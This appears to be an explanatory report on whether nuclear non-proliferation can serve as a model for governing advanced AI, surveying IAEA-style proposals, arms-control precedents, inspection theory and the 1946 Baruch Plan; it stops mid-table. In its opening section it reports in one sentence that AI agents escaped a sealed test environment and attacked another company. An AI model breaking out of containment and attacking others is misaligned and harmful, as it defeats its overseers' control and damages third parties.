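# Nuclear Non-Proliferation as a Model for Controlling Advanced AI

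## What is being compared, and what would make the comparison usable?

Nuclear non-proliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. Its central agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Governments have backed the treaty with inspections, export controls, security guarantees and the threat of sanctions or force, and the whole arrangement is called the non-proliferation regime. Since 2023, a growing number of AI executives, officials and researchers have proposed controlling advanced artificial intelligence along similar lines. Their proposals include an international inspectorate, restrictions on key materials, treaties between rivals, and deterrence. Specialists disagree about how much of the nuclear experience applies to AI, partly because they have different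 parts of that experience in mind.

The question has become more pressing in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly sealed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* contrasts this episode with the custody states keep over their warheads. In September, a candidate for UN Secretary-General asked for AI rules like those for nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Two months later, the UN chief urged governments to put AI safeguards in place within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

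### Who has drawn the comparison

According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Bill Gates likened AI to nuclear technology in 2019. Supporters and critics of the comparison both keep citing a proposal published on 22 May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need "something like an IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes and inspects civil nuclear energy. The proposed authority would oversee every project above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Projects below the threshold would need no licence.

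That is much more than the IAEA does. Its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons do not move civil nuclear material into military programmes (Afina and Lewis, 2023, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*). They do not decide which reactors may run.

By the end of June 2023, António Guterres, then UN Secretary-General, had endorsed the idea of an IAEA-like body. Altman also suggested a domestic counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees power plants, and Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) collected these statements and judged the differences between the technologies more important than the similarities. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited the IAEA as a guide in a 2025 interview. An interviewer had asked him whether he feared ending up like Robert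 Oppenheimer, and AI Frontiers notes that he did not explicitly accept that comparison.

People in Washington have used the nuclear comparison to support both building AI faster and restricting it. War on the Rocks reports that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach advanced AI first, and that in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". On 30 June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe described the capabilities of frontier models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons". *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, a news agency report in The Straits Times, presents his remark as a tacit defence of restriction. Eighteen days earlier, the government had used an export control to make Anthropic cut off access to its two most powerful models.

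In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI regulation to be modelled on aviation for now, with compulsory third-party testing and a government power to block dangerous releases. He adds that the strongest systems may come to look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", perhaps fairly soon, and that stricter measures might then be necessary. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian-language rendering of a September 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, omits this condition and reports that Amodei describes the most powerful models in those words. Amodei is less reserved about geopolitics. He expects AI to change strategy at least as much as nuclear weapons did, and he wants a coalition of democracies to share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries.

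### Four things called "the nuclear model"

Non-proliferation in the strict sense concerns states that do not have nuclear weapons. Under the NPT, these states agree never to acquire them and to accept safeguards, which are the IAEA's accounting, monitoring and inspection of nuclear material. In return they get access to civil nuclear technology and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers will pursue disarmament. Williams (2026), in *Disarmament by Replacement*, places this "grand bargain" at the root of the treaty. The most important nuclear material is fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium), because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without it.

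Arms control is separate from non-proliferation and takes place between the nuclear-armed states. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, negotiated limits on the number and type of their weapons and agreed on methods of verification, which let each side check that the other was complying. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear arsenals, has expired, and the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants in its discussions worried that this opens unknown territory.

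Deterrence does not require a treaty. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, so fear of retaliation keeps both from attacking. Arms control can make such a standoff more stable.

The safety regulation of civil nuclear power has little to do with rivalry between states. One government can do it alone, through a national regulator that licenses reactors, demands evidence that they are safe and investigates accidents.

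Some writers take up further strands. War on the Rocks discusses command and control, the rules on who may order a launch, and Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, treats it alongside deterrence, arms control and non-proliferation. Keeping the strands apart avoids a lot of confused argument. For example, if no inspector could track software as the IAEA tracks plutonium, that would count against an "IAEA for AI" but hardly against Altman's domestic safety regulator.

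### What goes into an AI model, and what comes out

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached. Developers train it by running a program that processes a very large body of data and adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs improve. Training requires data, large numbers of specialised chips, algorithms (the methods that turn computation into capability) and people skilled enough to combine them. Developers measure the amount of computation, or compute, in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

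Chips are the only manufactured objects among the four ingredients; data and algorithms travel as files or in people's heads. Few companies can make the best chips. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia dominates the design of advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates their production but depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML.

Training an AI model produces a set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating or paying for the training. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and models released this way are called open-weight models. Each additional nuclear warhead needs its own fissile material, whereas copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, although running the model at scale still takes chips.

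Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Officials and experts regularly compare this prospect to the first atomic bomb, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Since 2026, however, President Trump and his government have used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so Wilkins (2026), in *Urgent Calls To Halt AI Race Grow*, has to specify which meaning he intends. From here on, this report uses the older, narrower sense, except in quotations and names.

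### What researchers have used the analogy for

Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) systematically surveys 43 works. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then checked their reference lists for more. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that mention the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, those that make no recommendations, and those that only propose extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

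Under these rules, an essay that only rejects the comparison would probably not qualify, although Hatz mentions separately that Foreign Affairs, Foreign Policy and other outlets have published strong criticisms of the IAEA model. Her sample therefore leans towards people who thought the nuclear record could offer useful lessons. It is good evidence of what they found there, but not of how many specialists accept the analogy.

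Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

- *Early development.* These studies go back to the years between the discovery of fission and the first attempts at control. Grace (2015), for instance, examined the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign for secrecy among his colleagues and found its success limited or ambiguous at best.
- *International security and strategy.* The subject is rivalry, above all between the United States and China. Most of these scholars decline to call the competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has uses all over the economy. Stafford and colleagues (2022) modelled it as a cross between an arms race and a patent race, and found that investment in safety can raise the danger if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
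- *International institutions and agreements.* Most of the argument over an "IAEA for AI" belongs here, as does most of the work on verification.
- *Domestic safety regulation.* Researchers study reactor licensing, accident liability and incident reporting. Hatz finds this the newest group and a quite optimistic one.

Early works tended to focus on the 1940s, while more recent ones look at the IAEA, the NPT and later arms treaties. Hatz suspects that AI is changing so quickly that the most relevant precedent could shift before researchers have finished studying the previous one.

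The obvious way to use the nuclear analogy is as a template, by copying the institution and adjusting the details. Critics of the analogy nearly always target this use. Hatz's main finding is that the analogy also serves three other functions, none of which requires the two technologies to be closely alike.

The nuclear analogy is useful in three ways. First, it provides vocabulary. Nuclear strategists spent decades refining ideas such as stability and deterrence, and an analyst can use them to say exactly where AI differs from the nuclear case. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance, adapts these ideas. Second, the analogy works as a warning. Ord (2022) concluded from the Soviet penetration of the Manhattan Project that developers should not put off safety research in the belief that secrecy will preserve their lead.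 It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy cannot work for AI. Third, the analogy widens the range of options. In the 1940s, governments seriously discussed handing the most dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. Although the plan came to nothing, this precedent makes it easier to discuss something equally drastic now.

This only partly answers the critics. AI Frontiers objects to the template, but it also argues that nuclear framing inflates hopes of stopping the spread of models and diverts effort that ordinary standards bodies could put to better use. That complaint applies to the vocabulary too. Ratcliffe proposed no treaty or agency, but his use of a nuclear word lent support to controls that, as The Straits Times reports, the government had barely explained. The historical evidence is also limited. Hatz, drawing on the works she reviewed, points out that the nuclear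 age happened once and nobody can rerun it with a different policy to see what made the difference.

### Five tests

Using nuclear non-proliferation as a template is the most demanding form of the comparison, because a copied institution works only if the conditions that supported the original are present in the new setting. The differences that critics list most often point to five such conditions. Not every borrowed arrangement needs all five. A national safety regulator can work without deterrence, and two rivals can sign an arms treaty without a worldwide system of material control. Where a condition is missing, the nuclear case may still be useful as a warning.

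1. Is there a scarce input that someone can control? AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, and cartels work only if the members control something that outsiders cannot get without them. For AI the candidate is the advanced chip. Sastry and colleagues (2024), whose work Hatz summarises, favour controls on hardware because it is tangible and comes from a concentrated supply chain. They also concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel. The matter turns on how long the scarcity lasts, and on how much capability people can obtain without the newest chips.

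2. Can outsiders check compliance? Nuclear materials give off measurable signatures, and Afina and Lewis point out that inspectors can detect the tiniest traces. Finding the activity is half of the task. The other half is distinguishability, how easily an outsider can tell a permitted use from a forbidden one, which Hickey (2024) considers crucial after studying the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Baker (2023) thinks the difficulties manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips and if governments prepare the methods in advance. Time is a constraint of its own: Anthropic, in a passage that Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes, says that such regimes took decades to build and that "We don’t have that long."

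3. Does deterrence hold? Under MAD each side knows that the other could still retaliate after a first strike. A version for AI would need rivals who can see a dangerous project coming, can stop it, and have told each other beforehand what they will not tolerate. AI Frontiers draws attention to a difference that bears on the last of these. A state either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the strategic value of AI increases by degrees, which would make it harder to name the step that justifies an attack.

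4. Are the actors few, and can governments govern them? States built the bomb and kept it under guard. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts tens of firms and countries in AI development, and War on the Rocks observes that company heads without any democratic mandate decide which models to release. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent job, to be done before reaching for international frameworks.

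5. Is there a bargain worth joining? States without the bomb got something for renouncing it, and the superpowers wanted the NPT as well. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), as Hatz reports, think the treaty became possible only once Washington and Moscow were each vulnerable to the other and both gained from keeping further countries out. They contrast it with the American plan of 1946 for international control, which the Soviet Union rejected as a way of fixing the US lead in place. An AI agreement would have to offer something to the countries that are behind and ask something of those in front. The parties would also need a roughly common view of the danger, and the Federation of American Scientists finds the risks of AI far less certain, and more widely spread across civilian and military life, than the consequences of nuclear war.

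## How did attempts to control other powerful technologies turn out?

Governments have tried to restrict many technologies besides nuclear ones, with mixed results. The five attempts below differ in what the rule covered, who gained by breaking it, how others would notice a violation, and whether anyone acted when they did.

### Crossbows, 1139

In April 1139, Pope Innocent II opened the Second Lateran Council, which restricted the use of missile weapons in one of its thirty canons. *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, a Polish study of Church thinking on war, points out that the canon covered ordinary bows as well as crossbows, but only in fighting between Christians. Popular accounts describe it simply as a ban on the crossbow. Nearly a thousand prelates attended the council, which Innocent had called to repair an eight-year schism in the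 papacy and correct abuses among clergy and laity, according to Fordham's *Tenth Ecumenical Council*, an annotated translation of its decrees.

Commanders who ignored the canon risked excommunication, but they gained a weapon that was accurate at eighty yards and took little training or strength to use. Few seem to have been deterred. The Polish study finds that the canon had no major effect on warfare, and *The medieval crossbow as surgical instrument* calls the crossbow a dominant weapon of thirteenth-century battlefields. A crossbow bolt killed Richard the Lionheart in 1199, and as the Fitzwilliam Museum's *The crossbow in battle* recounts, Genoese crossbowmen fought for the French king at Crécy in 1346. Both armies in a battle could see the violations, but nobody with an army had a reason to punish them.

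### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.7:1.7. It also capped each of these ships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 16 inches. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set limits on smaller warships.

A navy that secretly exceeded its quota would have gained an advantage in the weapon that then mattered most at sea, but it would have had trouble keeping the secret. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and looked nothing like merchant ships. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes the British Admiralty telling the cabinet in 1932 that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for the number of ships or the size of their guns. Small excesses in tonnage might go undetected, but the Admiralty did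 not think they mattered much. The treaties therefore had no inspectors.

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces and agreed on none. A country with conscription could turn civilians into soldiers quickly, and a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Inspection could have dealt with this, as the Allies knew from supervising German disarmament after 1919, and France insisted on inspection. Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and inspectors would have shown France that the British promise to defend it was worth very little. The Americans did not want the Japanese looking closely at the defences of the Philippines.

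The naval system broke down through Japan's open withdrawal, not through secret cheating. Japan resented its lower quota, gave notice in December 1934, and was free of the limits from the end of 1936. It then built the *Yamato*, a battleship of well over 60,000 tons, behind screens, and Western navies underestimated the ship for years. This broke no agreement, but it showed that a determined government could hide a good deal even about a battleship. Coe and Vaynman credit the treaties with holding down spending on large warships for over a decade, while other kinds of arming continued.

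### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024), members instead consult each other about suspicions and, since 1987, have been supposed to file annual reports on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. Three full-time staff support the convention.

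The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and in 1973 set up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that eventually employed more than 50,000 people. It produced anthrax and smallpox in enormous quantities and prepared some of its agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Moscow stood to gain a class of weapon that its rivals had given up. The convention's own procedures did not detect the programme. Western governments learned its true scale from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

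Experts then spent a decade on a verification scheme, which the United States rejected in 2001 as both too weak and too intrusive. According to Wasil and colleagues, the American ambassador said that a cheat could still hide significant work at undeclared sites, and Washington also feared that inspectors would learn American companies' commercial secrets.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their chemical weapons stocks and production plants, destroy them under supervision, and open their chemical industries to routine inspections. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections for 193 member states. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can demand a "challenge inspection" at about twelve hours' notice. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive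 Council can stop the inspection. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, which was also the last of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons declared worldwide.

The word "declared" matters because of Syria. The country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American strikes, but its government went on using chemical weapons. Verification worked tolerably well, as investigators established this continued use. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's rights in the organisation in April 2021, but enforcement was poor because Russia's vetoes at the UN Security Council ruled out anything harsher. The situation changed only when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and its successors promised to cooperate.

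### Cryptography in the 1990s

The closest precedent for restricting software is an American attempt to keep encryption from spreading abroad. Encryption programs scramble data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. In practice, companies could freely sell mass-market products abroad only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. That allows about a trillion possible keys, few enough for an intelligence service to try them all. In 1995 a French student also did this, using about 120 workstations for eight days.

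Almost everyone outside the US security agencies stood to gain from evading the US limits on encryption exports. Foreign customers wanted privacy, and foreign software firms wanted the sales that American firms had to refuse. Evasion was also very hard to detect, because files sent over the internet don't go through customs. When the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released his free encryption program PGP in 1991, copies soon circulated overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case without charges. PGP's supporters later printed its source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. The government moved civilian encryption to a more lenient licensing system at the end of 1996, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to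 most foreign markets.

The controls probably bought some time, because American firms shipped weakened versions for most of the decade. They were also the policy of a single country. Frontier AI is easier to control than encryption in one respect, because the mathematics of encryption was public and one skilled programmer could write a good product, whereas building a frontier model takes a very large training run. In June 2026, Washington used an export control to make Anthropic cut off access to two models, but Anthropic was running them as a service on machines it controlled. Recalling weights already published would be much more like recalling PGP.

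### What Wasil and colleagues conclude for AI

Wasil and colleagues looked for lessons for AI in five arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, the OPCW, the BWC and the Wassenaar Arrangement. For each, they asked what it was for, what powers it had, who governed it and how it handled a violation.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a voluntary group of exporting states that keeps common lists of arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It succeeded CoCom, a stricter Cold War group. It has no inspectors and no procedure for expelling a member, and it decides everything by consensus. Russia has used the consensus rule to obstruct updates to the lists, so other members have had to set up controls outside the group.

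They mainly recommend strong verification, including on-site inspections, challenge inspections and continuous monitoring. They also suggest reserving some board seats for the leading AI powers, as the IAEA does with 13 of its 35, and hiring technical staff who can keep up with the field. Sharing the benefits of AI could attract members, much as the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry. They warn that neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can punish anyone directly. Both have to turn to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action against an ally.

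This is sensible advice, but the cases support it less firmly than the paper suggests. All five arrangements came into being, so they reveal little about why governments reached these agreements and abandoned others. Wasil and colleagues attribute the OPCW's effectiveness partly to its power to make challenge inspections, but no member requested one in the convention's first twenty-five years. The possibility of an inspection may have deterred some cheating, but this is hard to know. Recommending robust verification does not help much when governments refuse to be inspected, as they did over armies between the world wars and over biological weapons in 2001.

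### Why governments refuse inspection

Coe and Vaynman note that the world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016, and that rivals who arm in step often spend the money without gaining an advantage. The usual explanation for why they don't agree to stop is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in. But inspectors may learn more than whether the state is complying. A visit that confirms the absence of banned missiles can also reveal how to attack the base.

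They turn this into a model of two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches. Without inspectors, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret effort costs k and succeeds in each period with probability λ. Success is worth W to the cheat, while getting caught leaves it with V. The left-hand side is what cheating puts at risk. It equals S, the value both sides save by not arming or fighting, multiplied by the chance that the cheating comes to light. This happens if the effort succeeds, or if it has not yet succeeded and the other side detects it, which has probability τ. The factor δ discounts the future slightly.

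A more decisive weapon requires closer monitoring. In an invented example, δ is roughly 1, λ is 0.1, k is 1 and S is 10. If success is worth 30 more than getting caught, a detection chance of about 11% is enough to deter cheating. If success is worth 60 more, the other side needs a detection chance of about 44%.

Inspections increase openness (τ), but they also give the watching state useful military information. Past some level of openness, that state gains more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. An agreement is therefore possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is no more than the inspected state can safely allow. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat.

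Iraq is the starkest of these cases. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces and the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and keeping Saddam alive. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Saddam had something to hide.

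The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles turned out better. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then decided it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors would see too much. In the second round of talks, it proposed stationing inspectors at only one production facility, with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without exposing the design of the others. Around the same time, Moscow decided that its generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting secrets. The missiles and the rivalry had changed little, but both sides now saw much less risk in inspection. Wasil and colleagues mention a possible AI counterpart, hardware that would alert an international authority when it detects unauthorised code.

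### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), ask which technologies make inspection hard in the first place. They answer with two properties.

*Distinguishability* here means how easily one can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the two versions look different, are developed separately and appear in different places, and on how quickly one can be converted into the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look closely.

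*Integration* is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. A cheap technology with many uses is highly integrated. The more integrated it is, the more an inspector can learn about things the agreement does not cover.

Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 weapon technologies, some of which changed over time, giving 29 episodes in all. They call the worst combination, hard to distinguish and highly integrated, the "dead zone". The table shows where the cases discussed here fall. They left out cryptography as a support technology, but they expect most of the technologies they excluded to be hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They offer a forecast for AI.

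| Technology | Military use easy to distinguish? | Integration | Zone | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships | Yes | High | Limited inspection at most | Caps without inspectors |
| Nuclear technology | No | Low | Close inspection needed, and tolerable | Treaty with inspectors |
| Chemical weapons | No | Low in armed forces, high in industry | Close inspection needed, and tolerable | Ban with inspectors |
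| Biological weapons since 1953 | No | Low in armed forces, high in industry | Dead zone | Ban without inspectors |
| Cryptography | No | High | Dead zone, by the same criteria | One country's export controls, mostly dropped by 2000 |
| AI | No | High | Dead zone (forecast) | Open |

Crossbows are missing because Vaynman and Volpe's earliest episode, on firearms, begins in 1520.

Anti-satellite weapons are an example of the dead zone. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit them three times between 1978 and 1989, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that the necessary inspections would reveal too much about other American systems.

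Vaynman and Volpe expect the same for AI. The differences between military and civilian systems would lie deep in the code, so an inspector would need access to a system's inner workings. They expect governments to refuse that access because weapons and commercial products will use the same methods. *Dual Use Deception*, an announcement by Stanford's CISAC of a later talk by the pair, explicitly places AI foundation models (the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots) in the dead zone.

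This forecast may be unreliable because Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and modern biological weapons the same codes in the table but place them in different zones, which happen to match how the two treaties turned out. If a large civilian industry did not prevent inspections in chemistry, it need not prevent them in AI.

How intrusive inspections must be also depends on which activity an agreement restricts. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production takes place in a small number of large plants, while weapons work is small in scale and easy to pass off as ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors can therefore check the first ban with much less intrusion. For AI, inspectors would have no hope of determining whether a model is military, but checking for very large training runs may be more manageable.

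The two studies, which share an author, explain one of their best cases differently. An American proposal in the 1960s to freeze missile numbers failed, while the talks of the early 1970s succeeded. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that military missiles and space launchers had come to look different, because the missiles had moved into silos while the launchers had grown larger and stayed on open pads. If the first explanation is right, better monitoring tools might make an AI agreement workable. The second gives less reason for hope, unless military and civilian AI also come to look different.

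For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting behaviour instead of capabilities. Governments would watch for harmful acts rather than limit development, so they would discover a violation only after the damage was done. Such rules make violations easier to detect, but the record shows that someone must still be willing to punish them. The medieval Church banned a use that everyone could see, and Syria's chemical attacks did not stay secret either. The CISAC announcement mentions the narrower option of governing the existing weapons that AI is added to.

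### Weapons that nobody much wanted

The success of a weapons ban may depend more on how much countries want the weapons than on the treaty. President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its chemical stockpile in 1985, years before the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each treaty committed the United States to giving up weapons it had already decided it could largely do without. The Soviet Union still wanted biological weapons and kept making them despite the treaty.

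Both theoretical studies partly address this problem. Coe and Vaynman's model covers only states that would arm without a deal. Vaynman and Volpe leave out components and support technologies, where states have little to gain from mutual restraint, although including them would have made their results look stronger. They are less strict about motor vehicles, counting the absence of an agreement as strong support for the theory even though their table records no attempt to negotiate one.

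Battleships and long-range missiles are a better guide to AI, because the great powers badly wanted both and limited them anyway. The limits were caps that left every party with a large fleet or arsenal. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, would class AI with these weapons, since they attribute the rapidly growing American and Chinese investment in it to its potential to amplify a state's power. But rival navies could count battleships from outside the shipyard, and satellites could count missile silos.

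Of the technologies covered here, only nuclear technology was opened to inspectors even though governments wanted it badly and could not easily tell its military and civilian forms apart. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to its isolation from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal reactor secrets, but they did not fear for the secrets of their other industries or their army. A government that opened its AI data centres to inspectors would expose much more than one that opened its reactors.

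## Why did the plan for international control of atomic energy fail in 1946?

Governments accepted nuclear inspectors only after a more ambitious plan had failed. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere, including in the United States. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in August 1949. Attempts to control the technology had begun in 1939, when a physicist asked his colleagues not to publish their work.

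### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1933 that neutrons might start a chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction sets off more than one other. He kept the idea quiet because he saw its military use. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), only one other person had the idea in the next six years. In December 1938, the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, and published almost at once. Szilard meant to ask Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week.

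Szilard eventually persuaded Fermi to hold back his results, but in April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published a measurement showing that fission releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office began a secret project.

Szilard had more success keeping later discoveries secret. He stopped Fermi from publishing results on graphite, a material for slowing neutrons in a reactor, and kept an article on the idea of a plutonium bomb out of print. Inference, reviewing a history of nuclear secrecy, recounts that the discoverers of plutonium submitted their findings to a journal, but the details appeared only after the war. The Soviet Union learned from a spy in March 1943 that reactors could make plutonium for bombs. Soviet scientists also noticed that prominent American physicists had stopped publishing,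 and guessed why.

Some people concerned about AI have cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015), an announcement by the AI safety institute that published Grace's study, explains that she set out to check this story. Her verdict was lukewarm. According to Hatz's summary, she found that Szilard's efforts probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their work could lead to. MIRI cautioned that nobody had independently vetted these conclusions. The episode does suggest that voluntary secrecy can work for less obvious findings, which stayed hidden for longer. Once fission was public, the next step was too obvious to hide, and one laboratory's refusal to cooperate was enough to reveal it.

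### Bohr's appeal and the first plans

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, opposed scientific secrecy on principle and wanted governments to be more open too. In meetings with Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, he argued that the United States should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that his memorandum to Roosevelt warned of an arms race but did not explain how control would work. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr believed he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly came away suspecting that Bohr was a security risk.

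Churchill wanted to keep the atomic project secret from Moscow, but a Soviet agent in London had already sent a summary of the British programme's main report there in September 1941. Telling Stalin about the project in 1944 would therefore have given away less than Churchill and Roosevelt supposed, although it might not have gained much either.

American officials came to support some form of international control after Hiroshima. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run wartime research, proposed a plan with three stages. Countries would first exchange basic science through a UN agency, then gradually open their plants and raw materials to inspection. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Secretary of State James Byrnes had been more hawkish but adopted a version of the plan after finding that the bomb did not help him negotiate with the Soviets. In December,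 Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission that would study the problem.

### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, former head of a public power company. Consultants led by Oppenheimer wrote most of the committee's report, which it completed in March.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report held that inspecting national nuclear industries would not be enough. It proposed that a UN Atomic Development Authority own all uranium mines, refineries and plants that could make bomb material, and that governments shut down their own dangerous activities. Governments could still run power stations under the authority's licence and inspection. Inspectors would not have to judge what a government intended to do with a plant that could make bomb material, because having one would already break the rules.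 Vaynman and Volpe find that military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, and the ownership rule would have largely made up for this.

The authority would also carry out research, including on weapons. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the report, it would need this research to recognise new threats. Its plants would be spread across several countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed.

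The plan's reliance on "denaturing" civilian fuel was a technical weakness. Denaturing meant mixing in another isotope (a variant of the same element) so that the fuel would work in a reactor but not in a bomb. The report admitted that a skilled country could undo this, critics soon attacked the idea as impractical, and denaturing has not worked as hoped. The report also left open what should happen to existing bombs, probably on purpose, because some supporters wanted to destroy them and others wanted the UN to keep them.

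### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, his one major change was to add penalties that no country could veto in the Security Council. The original report had avoided discussing enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe find that Baruch also left mining and refining to private companies and insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Williams (2005), in a Carnegie Endowment analysis, adds that the United States would give up its bombs only once control was assured.

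Baruch presented his plan on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan that reversed the order.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | Owned by the authority | Private, with inspection or licences | Not under international ownership |
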